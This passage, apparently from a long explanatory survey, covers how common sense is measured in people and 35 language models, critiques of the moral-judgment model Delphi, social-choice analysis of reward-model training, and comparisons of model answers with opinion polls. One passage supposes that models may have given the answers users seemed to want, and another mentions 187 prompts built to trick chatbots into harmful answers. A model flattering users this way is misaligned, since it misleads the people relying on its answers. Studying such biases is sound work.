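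People also misjudge what others believe, at least on some topics. CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, a project page from Watts's research group, reports that raters systematically overestimated how many others would agree with religious claims but were almost exactly right about technical ones. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, a study of what people mean by everyday words and politicians' names, found a similar error. Participants expected about two-thirds of others to share their answer, whether the true share was close to zero or as high as 80%.

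### How much a whole group shares

The share of the claims that count as common sense depends on the cut-off. A press report, *Common sense is not actually very common*, gives 44% of claims at a threshold of 75% and 6.6% when everyone has to agree. The report describes the threshold as a share of respondents, but it is more likely a minimum commonsensicality score, because the median claim scored 70%. To score 75%, a claim needs at least 78% of raters to give the same answer, even if all raters predict the majority correctly.

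The 6.6% figure probably understates how many claims nearly everyone accepts, because one careless click among 23 raters disqualifies a claim. If 97% of people accept a claim, all 23 people in a random group will accept it only about half the time ($0.97^{23} \approx 0.50$).

Whiting and Watts also asked how many people share a whole set of beliefs. They define a population as having *pq* common sense if at least a fraction $p$ of its members give the same answers on at least a fraction $q$ of the claims. Nobody could rate all 4,407 claims, so they trained a statistical model on the 102,300 ratings they had and used it to predict the rest. They then chose 50 claims, ranging from undisputed to divisive, and searched the predictions for groups of people who gave the same answers.

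The results appear in Liu's (2024) slides on the study, titled *Whiting and Watts (2024)*. About 8% of people shared a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody shared half. Whiting and Watts think even these figures are too high, because their model tended to overestimate agreement. Whiting told Magubane that each person's idea of common sense "may be uniquely their own".

That conclusion sounds more dramatic than the disagreement behind it, because people can share a very small set of beliefs and still agree about most everyday things. To match on a claim, people had to give the same answers to both questions. Suppose that everyone gives the most popular pair of answers 90% of the time, independently for each claim. Any two people would then agree about most claims, but only 7% of people would give the most popular answers on all 25 claims in half of the set of 50 ($0.9^{25} \approx 0.07$).

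The choice of claims lowers the figures too. The collection includes claims that few people would call common sense, such as "We should sign up for the mailing list" and a claim that a particular congresswoman will be an effective leader. Some of the ATOMIC claims are garbled, including one in which "max intends to to gain person's friendship". The differences between kinds of claim are more reliable than any overall percentage because they depend less on how many campaign slogans the collection contains.

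### The same questions for 35 models

Nguyen and colleagues asked each model both questions about every claim, in separate chats so that one answer couldn't influence the other. They told the models to begin with "yes" or "no" and recorded whichever answer was more probable.

They scored models and people in the same way. A model's consensus, $C$, is the share of claims on which its own view matches the human majority's. Its awareness, $A$, is the share on which it correctly predicts the majority's view. Its commonsensicality is

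$$M = \sqrt{C \times A}$$

A model that agrees with the majority on 80% of the claims and predicts the majority view correctly on 70% has a commonsensicality of $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.70} \approx 75\%$. Because the two scores are multiplied, a high score on one only partly makes up for a low score on the other. A model that scores 100% and 50% averages 75%, but its commonsensicality is about 71%.

Because people's scores vary widely, Nguyen and colleagues compared each model with each of the 2,046 people, on the 50 claims that person had rated, rather than with a single human score. Twenty-five of the 35 models ranked below the median person, and the best, Mixtral-8x22B, ranked above 64.5% of people. The table gives selected results.

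| | Released | Consensus | Awareness | Commonsensicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | April 2024 | 80.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April version | April 2024 | 78.0% | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | October 2022 | 79.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| Median person | | | | 79.4% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.9% | 79.6% | 75.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 73.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | July 2023 | 48.5% | 44.5% | 46.5% |

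Within a model family, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 9 points. But Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, scored higher than GPT-5. The scores also weren't clearly related to which models people like to use. Among the 24 models rated on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers, the correlation between rating and commonsensicality was 0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

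GPT-5 scored low mainly because it disagreed with most people, rather than because it didn't know what they think. It ranked 25th of the 35 models on consensus but 11th on awareness. These figures mean it must have rejected the majority's view on at least 8% of the claims while correctly predicting that view. For some claims, this is hardly a fault. Claude 3 Opus lost consensus points for disagreeing that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", although it correctly predicted that most people would agree. Only 12 of the 21 people who rated that claim agreed with it. If two of those 12 had disagreed instead, Claude's own answer would have counted as right and its prediction as wrong.

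A model's score therefore still depends on a gold answer, which now comes from a vote. The margin does not affect the score, so a 12 to 9 vote counts as much as a unanimous one.

Some of the surprising rankings may also reflect how readily a model agrees with claims. Each claim is in the collection because somebody thought it self-evident or hoped to persuade others of it, so the majority of people probably accepted most of them. A model that agreed with every claim would therefore score well without having any common sense. A model that tended to disagree would score poorly, which could explain why the smallest Flan-T5 model scored 34%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

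### Treating a model as a population

Nguyen and colleagues also used the models' probabilities in a way that preserves how strongly a model favors one answer. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70%, they treat it as a population in which 70% of people agree. They then calculate each claim's commonsensicality within that population and compare it with the human figure. For example, GPT-3.5 gave "yes" a probability of 95% when asked whether it agreed with the claim about experience and running a country, but only 40% when asked whether others would agree. The claim therefore scored 0.60, compared with 0.83 among people.

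Across all the claims, the best model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the human scores. For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the human raters into two random halves, scored every claim using each half's ratings, and found an average correlation of 0.60 between the two sets of scores.

This comparison somewhat favors the models. Each half had only about 11 or 12 ratings per claim, so chance lowered the correlation between the halves. Nguyen and colleagues compared the models with all 23 ratings. By the standard formula for the effect of sample size, two full samples of people would correlate at about $2 \times 0.60 / (1 + 0.60) = 0.75$. The best model's correlation was further from 0.75 than from 0.60.

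A regression combining all 35 models explained 36% of the variation in the human scores, while the best single model explained 17%, so the models evidently contain different information about which beliefs people share. Many models gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 1, whereas people were often divided. Gemini Pro 1.0 also rated figures of speech as more commonsensical than literal statements, while people did the reverse. Models also have trouble matching the share of people who hold each opinion in opinion polls.

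### Objections to the survey method

Most people can share a belief that is false. *Appeals to common sense don't convince anyone*, an article by F.D. Flam in the Butler Eagle, recounts that the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher James Beattie counted as common sense that things equal to the same thing are equal to one another, that "There is a God", and that he had a soul distinct from his body. If most people in Beattie's Aberdeen agreed with him, a model scored on whether it matched the majority there would have had to affirm all three beliefs to get a perfect score.

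Nguyen and colleagues reply that they are not measuring truth. They follow a social science tradition that treats common sense as the beliefs that members of a community share and expect each other to share. The reply is fair, but it changes what a low score means. A model with low awareness misjudges what its community believes, which is a shortcoming in almost any assistant. If awareness is high but consensus is low, the model knows what its community believes but disagrees, and whether that is bad depends on who is right. Reporting the two scores separately is therefore more useful than combining them.

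The raters are a narrow reference population. All but 10 of the 2,141 people first recruited were in the United States, and the claims were in English. In the final sample, 80% were white, 62% had at least a four-year college degree, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by about two to one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that by "humans" they mean this group, and note that other researchers can apply the method to any population. They don't know, for instance, how GPT-4o would rank among American college students alone. The second question also leaves "most other people" undefined, so a model trained on text from around the world might reasonably answer about a different group than a rater in Ohio would.

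People also have an advantage because their own votes help decide the majority. Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of this by recalculating the scores with each model's vote added to the human votes. Most scores rose by 1 to 2 points, and the ranking barely changed. Based on the published figures, one more model would pass the human median.

The models may also have given the answers the user seemed to want. Nguyen and colleagues tried several prompts that clarified the model's role, examined the reasons some GPT models gave, and concluded that these models were probably giving their own answers. That check covers only a few models, and it doesn't rule out a general tendency to agree.

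Most of the models are old by the standards of late 2026. Thirty-four of the 35 came out by June 2024, and the other, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. Newer models were not consistently better within the study. The correlation between model and human scores for individual claims fell from 0.33 for GPT-3.5 to 0.13 for GPT-4o, but it rose with model size in the Falcon family. These results therefore don't establish whether the latest models still have the gap.

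The mix of claims affects the results for models as it does for people. Nguyen and colleagues found that almost all the models scored significantly higher on facts and the physical world, and lower on figures of speech and social life. They note that the collection largely leaves out some kinds of common sense, such as working out what another person believes. The survey measures which statements a model accepts, so it doesn't measure whether the model would use them to answer a question, such as one about a car wash.

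### Single verdicts on moral questions

Raters classed 3,191 of the survey's 4,407 claims as normative, a category that covers judgments, values and social conventions. Yejin Choi's group tried to learn such norms directly from crowds with Delphi, a model of everyday moral judgment.

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) built Delphi from Unicorn, the model that had nearly matched people on Social IQa. They trained Unicorn further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of people's judgments that they compiled from five existing datasets. Given a new situation, Delphi outputs the judgment it predicts is most likely, either as yes or no or as a short phrase. It labels mowing the lawn late at night "rude", but labels it okay "if you live in the middle of nowhere".

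Delphi matched people's judgments far more often than GPT-3 did. It had also learned how small details change a judgment, which would be hard to capture in a list of fixed rules. But a single verdict doesn't show whether 95% of people would call the mowing rude or only 55%.

Jiang and colleagues relate their method to the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to study ethics from the bottom up, by looking for patterns in many people's moral judgments. He later added top-down principles of justice, which could overrule a popular belief. Delphi covers only the bottom-up part, and Jiang and colleagues call it a first step.

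Critics objected to both the data and the idea. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, point out that all five datasets drew at least partly on Reddit, a discussion site whose users are younger and more often male than the general population. Three relied substantially on one forum, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Where the datasets recorded who the annotators were, they were overwhelmingly white and American. For some of the data, researchers know only that the annotators worked on Mechanical Turk, according to Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*

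Talat and colleagues also note that the labels don't record disagreement. Three crowd workers judged whether an answer was plausible, and the majority's view became the gold label. Three people are too few to settle a divisive question. If 70% of the population would accept an answer, a random panel of three will reject it about 22% of the time.

Someone who reads all of Delphi's judgments as ethical verdicts will misunderstand some of them. Its answer "It's bad" about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is medical advice, and its answer "you shouldn't" about a Mormon drinking coffee is a religious rule.

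Talat and colleagues' deeper objection is that Delphi gives users verdicts on whether actions are acceptable, although Jiang and colleagues present it as a description of people's judgments. A system that gives one verdict has to choose a view where people disagree, instead of reporting the disagreement as a survey can. Talat and colleagues add that moral norms change through debate and dissent, so the average opinion at one moment can't replace that process. A model trained on such an average would produce verdicts against most reformers' views until those views had prevailed.

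Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi has biases and inconsistencies and that its data mainly reflect English-speaking American culture. They defend it by arguing that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applicants, and that models without moral training perform worse at moral judgment. That is a good reason to teach a model about norms, but it doesn't justify giving one verdict on questions that divide people. The same group soon tried an alternative.

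### Several values for one situation

More than four million queries had reached Delphi's public demo, and they became raw material for the next project. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, filtered 1.3 million of them down to 31,000 usable situations. They then had GPT-4 list the considerations that bear on each one and say whether each consideration supports the action, opposes it or could do either. The result is ValuePrism, a dataset with about seven considerations per situation. It distinguishes three kinds:

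- values, which are goods that people pursue, such as honesty or safety;
- rights, which are claims that a person has against others;
- duties, which are obligations that a person owes to others.

Sorensen and colleagues used ValuePrism to train Kaleido, a much smaller open model that can list considerations, rate their relevance, classify whether they support or oppose an action, and explain why. Their system produces a full list by generating 100 candidates, then removing irrelevant ones and near-duplicates.

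One user described the situation "someone cuts me off. i honk ten times". Kaleido lists safety as a value that supports the honking, and courtesy, respect and harmony as values that oppose it. It also lists conflicting duties to express displeasure and to be a considerate driver. Delphi would have given only a phrase such as "It's rude".

Crowd workers checked a tenth of ValuePrism, with three workers seeing each item. All three rated the item good in 91% of cases and accepted its direction in 87%. Workers invited to add missing considerations did so only 0.35% of the time. This is weak evidence that the lists are complete, because adding an item takes more effort than approving one, and people who have just read seven sensible considerations may not think of another.

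In another test, raters compared Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's for 200 situations. Overall, they preferred the lists from the three largest of Kaleido's five versions to GPT-4's, and rated them more accurate and more complete. But raters tended to favor longer lists, so part of the advantage may come from length.

GPT-4 wrote the considerations, so Sorensen and colleagues also checked whose values they reflect. They recruited 613 people from varied backgrounds, with a focus on marginalized groups, and collected 31,000 judgments on 683 considerations in 100 situations. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with the considerations or found a perspective missing.

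That result is reassuring about the lists but provides little evidence that people agree on what to do. Almost anyone can accept that both honesty and a friend's feelings matter when deciding whether to tell a white lie. People disagree mainly over which matters more, and participants in the study didn't have to choose. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values that can't be reduced to one, from political pluralism, which concerns diversity among citizens. One person can feel torn between honesty and kindness, and people who all recognize both values can still disagree about whether to tell the lie.

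Kaleido's lists come close to Overton pluralism, but they present reasons rather than people's views. They also don't show how many people would put each reason first. Someone could learn from such a list why neighbors might mind late-night mowing, but would still have to ask how many do.

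## Theory: what is lost when preferences are averaged

Unlike Kaleido's lists, the scores used in post-training come from people's choices between responses, but each response gets only one score. Several groups have proved what such a score favors when raters disagree, and some have proposed replacements for it.

### From comparisons to one score

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$ and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often raters prefer one response to the other:

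$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose again that 60 of 100 raters prefer a blunt reply and 40 prefer a gentle one. The best fit puts the blunt reply ahead by $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$. Two groups with firm and opposite views would produce this lead, but so would a hundred people who barely care and who each choose the blunt reply 60% of the time.

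The next stage of training can widen the gap. Developers adjust the language model to earn high scores while keeping it close to its starting version. In the ideal case, the new probability of each response is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors high scores. If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, it ends up blunt 60% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 88% with $\beta = 5$ and 98% with $\beta = 10$. A survey of this research by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warns that strong optimization can magnify small errors in how the scores combine people's preferences.

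### Ranking by Borda count

The response that most raters prefer gets the higher score when there are only two responses, but it may not get the highest when there are three or more. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as which group a rater belongs to. The paper proves that, with hidden context, the scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it.

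Suppose raters rank three replies to a question about overdue library books. The order is A, B, C for 60% of them and B, C, A for the other 40%.

| Reply | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fine everyone | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B: fine only adults | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C: fine nobody | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

B wins by 1.4 to 1.2, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the same preferences puts B about 0.3 ahead of A. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

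This happens because the formula gives each response a single score, and those scores have to fit all the comparisons at once. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. B averages 70%, because it beats C every time and A 40% of the time, while A averages 60%, because it beats each of the others 60% of the time.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that the result may not hold if raters see some pairs more often than others. For example, if raters compared A and B far more often than the other pairs, A would come out ahead.

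Real reward models also can't score each response independently, because the same parameters produce every score. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a proof that a simple reward model, which adds up fixed features of a response, can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every rater agrees which is better. The proof doesn't establish how common such cases are.

How developers prepare the data can also change the winner. Many collect several votes on each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. According to the same survey, training on those choices ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote, which is called the Copeland rule. A now wins because it beats both rivals.

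B is nobody's last choice, so many people would call Borda's choice of B a fair compromise. Critics object that Borda favors bland options over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists it as a known failure that Borda can reject an option that beats every other option head-to-head, as A does here.

A more serious problem for language models is that the result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would win by 60% to 40%. A model generates the replies that raters compare, so it may by chance produce many near-copies of C, and each copy would increase B's lead. Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claimed to rank the replies A, C, B, then B's average would fall to 0.8 and A would win.

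### Strength of preference

Comparisons also don't record how much each choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority then has slightly less to read, but poorer students lose information about how to pay for college.

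No training method can reliably correct for this using comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove it with two imaginary populations. In the first, a reply benefits half the people by 3 and harms the others by 1, for an average of +1. In the second, it benefits half the people by 1 and harms the others by 3, for an average of −1. Half of each population prefers the reply, so the comparisons look identical. The scores can still rank responses by average benefit under some conditions, for example if the hidden differences between raters add the same kind of random variation to every response.

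Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average benefit can be lost in the worst case. Suppose benefits range from 0 to 1, and raters choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99% of the time. If each rater makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average. They proved that standard reward-model training guarantees about 16% when nothing keeps the model close to its starting version. When training does keep it close, the worst case can be far worse. These figures come from populations constructed to make the loss large, so they don't estimate the loss in an ordinary chatbot.

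One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the 39%. It looks for a model whose responses do as well as possible in comparisons against the strongest rival model, without using scores. If raters' preferences form a cycle, so that no response beats all the others, the model mixes several responses. In the library example it would always give A, so the better guarantee for the average does not help the 40% who rank A last.

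### Replacements for the single score

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each response a range of scores. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each response and predicts choices by

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference into a probability. Suppose one reply has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.2, while another has a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 2. Standard training would favor the second. A cautious developer could compare the low ends of the two ranges instead and choose the first, which probably upsets fewer people. But there is no proof that the learned spread matches people's real disagreement, and Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when it does. The spread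 also doesn't show who disagrees.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) keeps groups of raters separate. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.) The paper proves a lower bound on how far a model trained on one score falls short of the best model for a particular group. The bound is higher for small groups and for groups with unusual preferences. If raters split into groups of 80% and 20%, the bound is four times as high for the smaller group.

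Their method learns one reward model per group. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains the reward models and repeats. It then trains the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{u} F_u(\pi)$$

Here $F_u(\pi)$ is how well language model $\pi$ does according to group $u$'s reward model. Suppose the groups score two answers as follows:

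| Answer | 80% group | 20% group | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The average picks X and the max-min rule picks Y. The max-min rule guarantees that no other available answer would leave the worst-off group with a higher score. The rule would make the same choice even if the smaller group were 1% of raters, so a very small group with extreme views could decide the outcome.

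The rule also requires scores that are comparable between groups, which Bradley–Terry scores are not. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 0.6 to both of the smaller group's scores leaves its preferences unchanged. But the lowest score for X is then 0.7 and the lowest for Y is still 0.6, so the rule picks X. The comparisons alone don't put the groups' scores on a common scale, so developers need another way to do it.

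The third proposal is to reproduce the split among raters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models and gives each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every two responses, the total weight of the reward models that score the first higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. For the library replies, two reward models would be enough, one that ranks them A, B, C with a weight of 0.6 and one that ranks them B, C, A with a weight of 0.4. A developer could then show users an answer from each model, let users pick a model, or choose one at random according to the weights.

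The method doesn't require information about who the raters are, but it does require several raters for each pair. Halpern and colleagues prove that a fairly small set of reward models is enough for approximate calibration. On the order of $1/\varepsilon$ models are enough for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$, however many raters there are. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP.

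A set of reward models can match how raters split on every pair of replies without matching their first choices. Suppose half the raters rank three replies A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, so every pair splits evenly. Two equally weighted reward models that rank the replies B, A, C and C, A, B produce the same even splits, but one of them ranks B first, which no rater does. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that fixing it would require richer data, such as full rankings.

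### Tests on models

The experiments are much narrower than the theory. To test distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B reward models on pairs of responses labeled for either helpfulness or harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data by the other criterion, so that the request wouldn't reveal which criterion applied. The method detected the mixture, attributing 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context when the criteria were mixed, compared with 11% for helpfulness alone and 23% for harmlessness alone.

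They also tried 187 prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A distributional model did so 32.1% of the time when the researchers compared average scores, but only 13.4% when they compared the low ends of the score ranges. The distributional model was 66.2% accurate at judging helpfulness, against 68.2% for the ordinary one. The hidden disagreement was between two sets of instructions, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can represent groups of people who disagree. The researchers also didn't train a chatbot with the reward models.

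For MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for two simulated groups. The 80% group wanted positive reviews and the 20% group wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the max-min method produced short, positive ones. This was an easy test because a short positive review can please both groups, and it didn't include a case like X and Y, where one group has to give something up.

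The next experiment used a larger model, Tulu 2 7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. As one group grew to outnumber the other ten to one, a single reward model's accuracy on the smaller group's choices fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The max-min model did better for the smaller group than models trained on such uneven data. But it seems to have learned from evenly split groups, so it is fairer to compare it with a single-reward model trained on an even split. In that comparison, the max-min model's win rate against the original Tulu model was only 1 to 8 points higher across six simulated groups. With 50 test prompts, chance could explain differences of that size.

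Halpern and colleagues tested calibration on four datasets, three with human raters and one with scores from models. Sets of two to four reward models based on Llama 3 8B matched the raters' splits better than any single reward model that makes all-or-nothing predictions could. That is a low bar, because on a pair that splits 60–40, such a reward model has a squared error of at least $0.4^2 = 0.16$, whereas a single Bradley–Terry score can predict 60% exactly. The reward models in each set ranked new responses differently, which is what a pluralistic system needs. But the researchers used them only to rank responses, not to train a language model with each, so it is unclear how different the trained models would be.

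### Three classes of benchmark

A benchmark can average away disagreement just as training can. Sorensen and colleagues, whose three forms of pluralism describe models, also define three classes of pluralistic benchmark:

- **Multi-objective benchmarks** report a model's score on each objective separately, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A model stays at the top of the leaderboard unless another does at least as well on every objective and better on one.
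- **Trade-off steerable benchmarks** test whether one model can shift between different ways of weighing the objectives when asked.
- **Jury-pluralistic benchmarks** estimate how each member of a chosen group would rate a response, then combine the ratings by a stated rule.

The answers X and Y show the difference. If each group's satisfaction is an objective, a multi-objective benchmark puts both answers at the top, because each is better for one group. A trade-off steerable benchmark checks whether the model gives X when told to maximize the average and Y when told to protect the worst-off group. A jury-pluralistic benchmark has to pick a winner. For ratings $j_1, \dots, j_n$, Sorensen and colleagues suggest a family of rules with an adjustable aversion to inequality, $\alpha$:

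$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{j_1^{\,p} + \dots + j_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p = 1 - \alpha$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the formula is the ordinary average, and X wins by 0.74 to 0.60. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the geometric mean, and Y wins by 0.60 to 0.58. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the lowest rating counts, and Y wins by 0.60 to 0.10.

Comparing models on a multi-objective benchmark takes a lot of work when the list of objectives is long, and jury-pluralistic benchmarks need a lot of data to estimate each juror's ratings. Trade-off steerable benchmarks assume that values such as honesty and kindness can be traded off on a common scale, which many philosophers deny.

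### When only one action is possible

One objection is that a system sometimes has to choose. A chatbot can describe three policies on library fines, but the software that issues the fines can follow only one. Keeping several reward models doesn't help with that choice unless somebody also decides how to combine them.

*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) studies this problem for two users who must share one option. The same ratings can lead to different choices under two established rules. The paper therefore separates whether a model applies a given rule correctly from who has the authority to choose the rule when none is specified. A model could apply a rule correctly and still lack the authority to decide that the average matters more than the worst-off user.

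The usual reply to the objection is that a system must choose, but its developers should state the rule it uses. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argued for drawing on the theory of voting to do this. Sorensen and colleagues likewise want developers to state how they combine any objectives and to publish the separate scores. This seems right, because a system that combines preferences follows some rule even if nobody states it. Standard training already applies something close to Borda count, though few of the people who supply the ratings would know that.

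Stating the rule doesn't make it fair. Wu and Bodhwani list options including population weighting, equal weighting, consensus, max-min, random choice and deliberation, and note that each reflects different priorities. Choosing between X and Y at random, in proportion to group size, would give the smaller group its preferred answer one time in five. Safety limits also affect the outcome because they remove some views before any rule applies. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to report who set the limits and whether the limits exclude some populations more than others. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest that the people affected or a legitimate institution may need to approve both the limits and the rule.

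## Comparisons of model answers with opinion polls

Researchers can test distributional pluralism with opinion polls, which record what share of a population chose each option. They ask a model the same question, work out how its answers divide among the options, and measure how far those shares differ from the poll's.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for this research with OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans. The study compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the US public as a whole and of 60 groups defined by traits such as age, religion and party. For each question, it treated the probabilities that a model gave to the options' letters as its next token as the model's distribution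 of opinion.

Survey options often run in order, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all". OpinionQA therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability has to move, and how many steps, to turn one distribution into the other. With $N$ options, the largest possible distance is $N-1$, so the alignment score for a question is

$$A = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

Suppose everyone picks the first of four options. A model that always picks the second is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model that always picks the fourth is three steps away and scores 0.

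All 60 groups gave answers closer to those of the US public than any model's were. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. Models trained with human feedback matched the public less closely than base models did. One model trained with human feedback, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and it put over 99% on approval of Joe Biden.

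Santurkar and colleagues report that the answers of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to the opinions of liberal, educated and well-off people than to those of other groups. These models did not represent liberals well either. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with very conservative people, where a higher score means closer agreement, whereas the older base model davinci scored 0.774 and 0.772. The tuned model was further than davinci from every ideological group, and furthest from conservatives.

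All nine models represented the opinions of people over 65 and widowed people poorly. OpenAI's raters included almost nobody over 65, which could explain part of this, but it can't be the whole explanation because the base models were never trained on feedback from raters.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. They tested one Anthropic model, whose answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%.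 In the polls, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose that answer.

Asking the model how someone from Russia would answer brought its answers closer to Russian opinion overall, but sometimes moved them too far. For example, about 31% of both Americans and Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how a Russian would answer. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not reliably bring its answers closer to those of people who speak those languages.

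### What a single distance can hide

Later studies use several distances, and each misses something. One is total variation distance, already used in the library example:

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which people choose three answers in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model chooses them in the proportions 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The distance is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1, which looks like a good match even though the model never gives the third answer, which one person in ten chose.

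The Jensen–Shannon divergence is more sensitive to a missing answer. It takes the average of the two distributions, $M = (P+Q)/2$, and measures how far each one is from that average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ from the scoring of ProtoQA:

$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Unlike $D$ alone, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite when the model never gives one of the answers people chose. With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 to 1, and in the example it is about 0.057. A model that gave the three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would have the same total variation distance of 0.1 but a divergence of only 0.010, because it still sometimes gives the third answer. GlobalOpinionQA's similarity score is one minus the square root of this divergence. A divergence of 0.057 is still small and doesn't identify the missing answer, so Wu and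 Bodhwani recommend checking uncommon answers separately.

Errors for different groups can also cancel out. In the earlier example, the model that reversed the answers of two equal groups has an overall distance of zero but a distance of 0.6 within each group.

### Three ways to read a model's answers

A model has no fixed set of answers to count like poll responses, so researchers need another way to get a percentage for each option. OpinionQA used the probabilities that models assigned to the option letters. Researchers can also ask a model the question many times and count the replies, or ask it to state what percentage of people would choose each option.

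Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used a biased coin to show how much the result depends on the way a model's distribution is measured. They told models the coin's probability of landing heads and asked for a flip. The next-token probabilities of "H" and "T" were far from the stated figure. The models came much closer when they wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the percentage.

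They then asked about the opinions of particular groups, using questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA and new ones about which books people would read. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers.

| Model | First-token probabilities | 30 answers in one reply | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
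| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |

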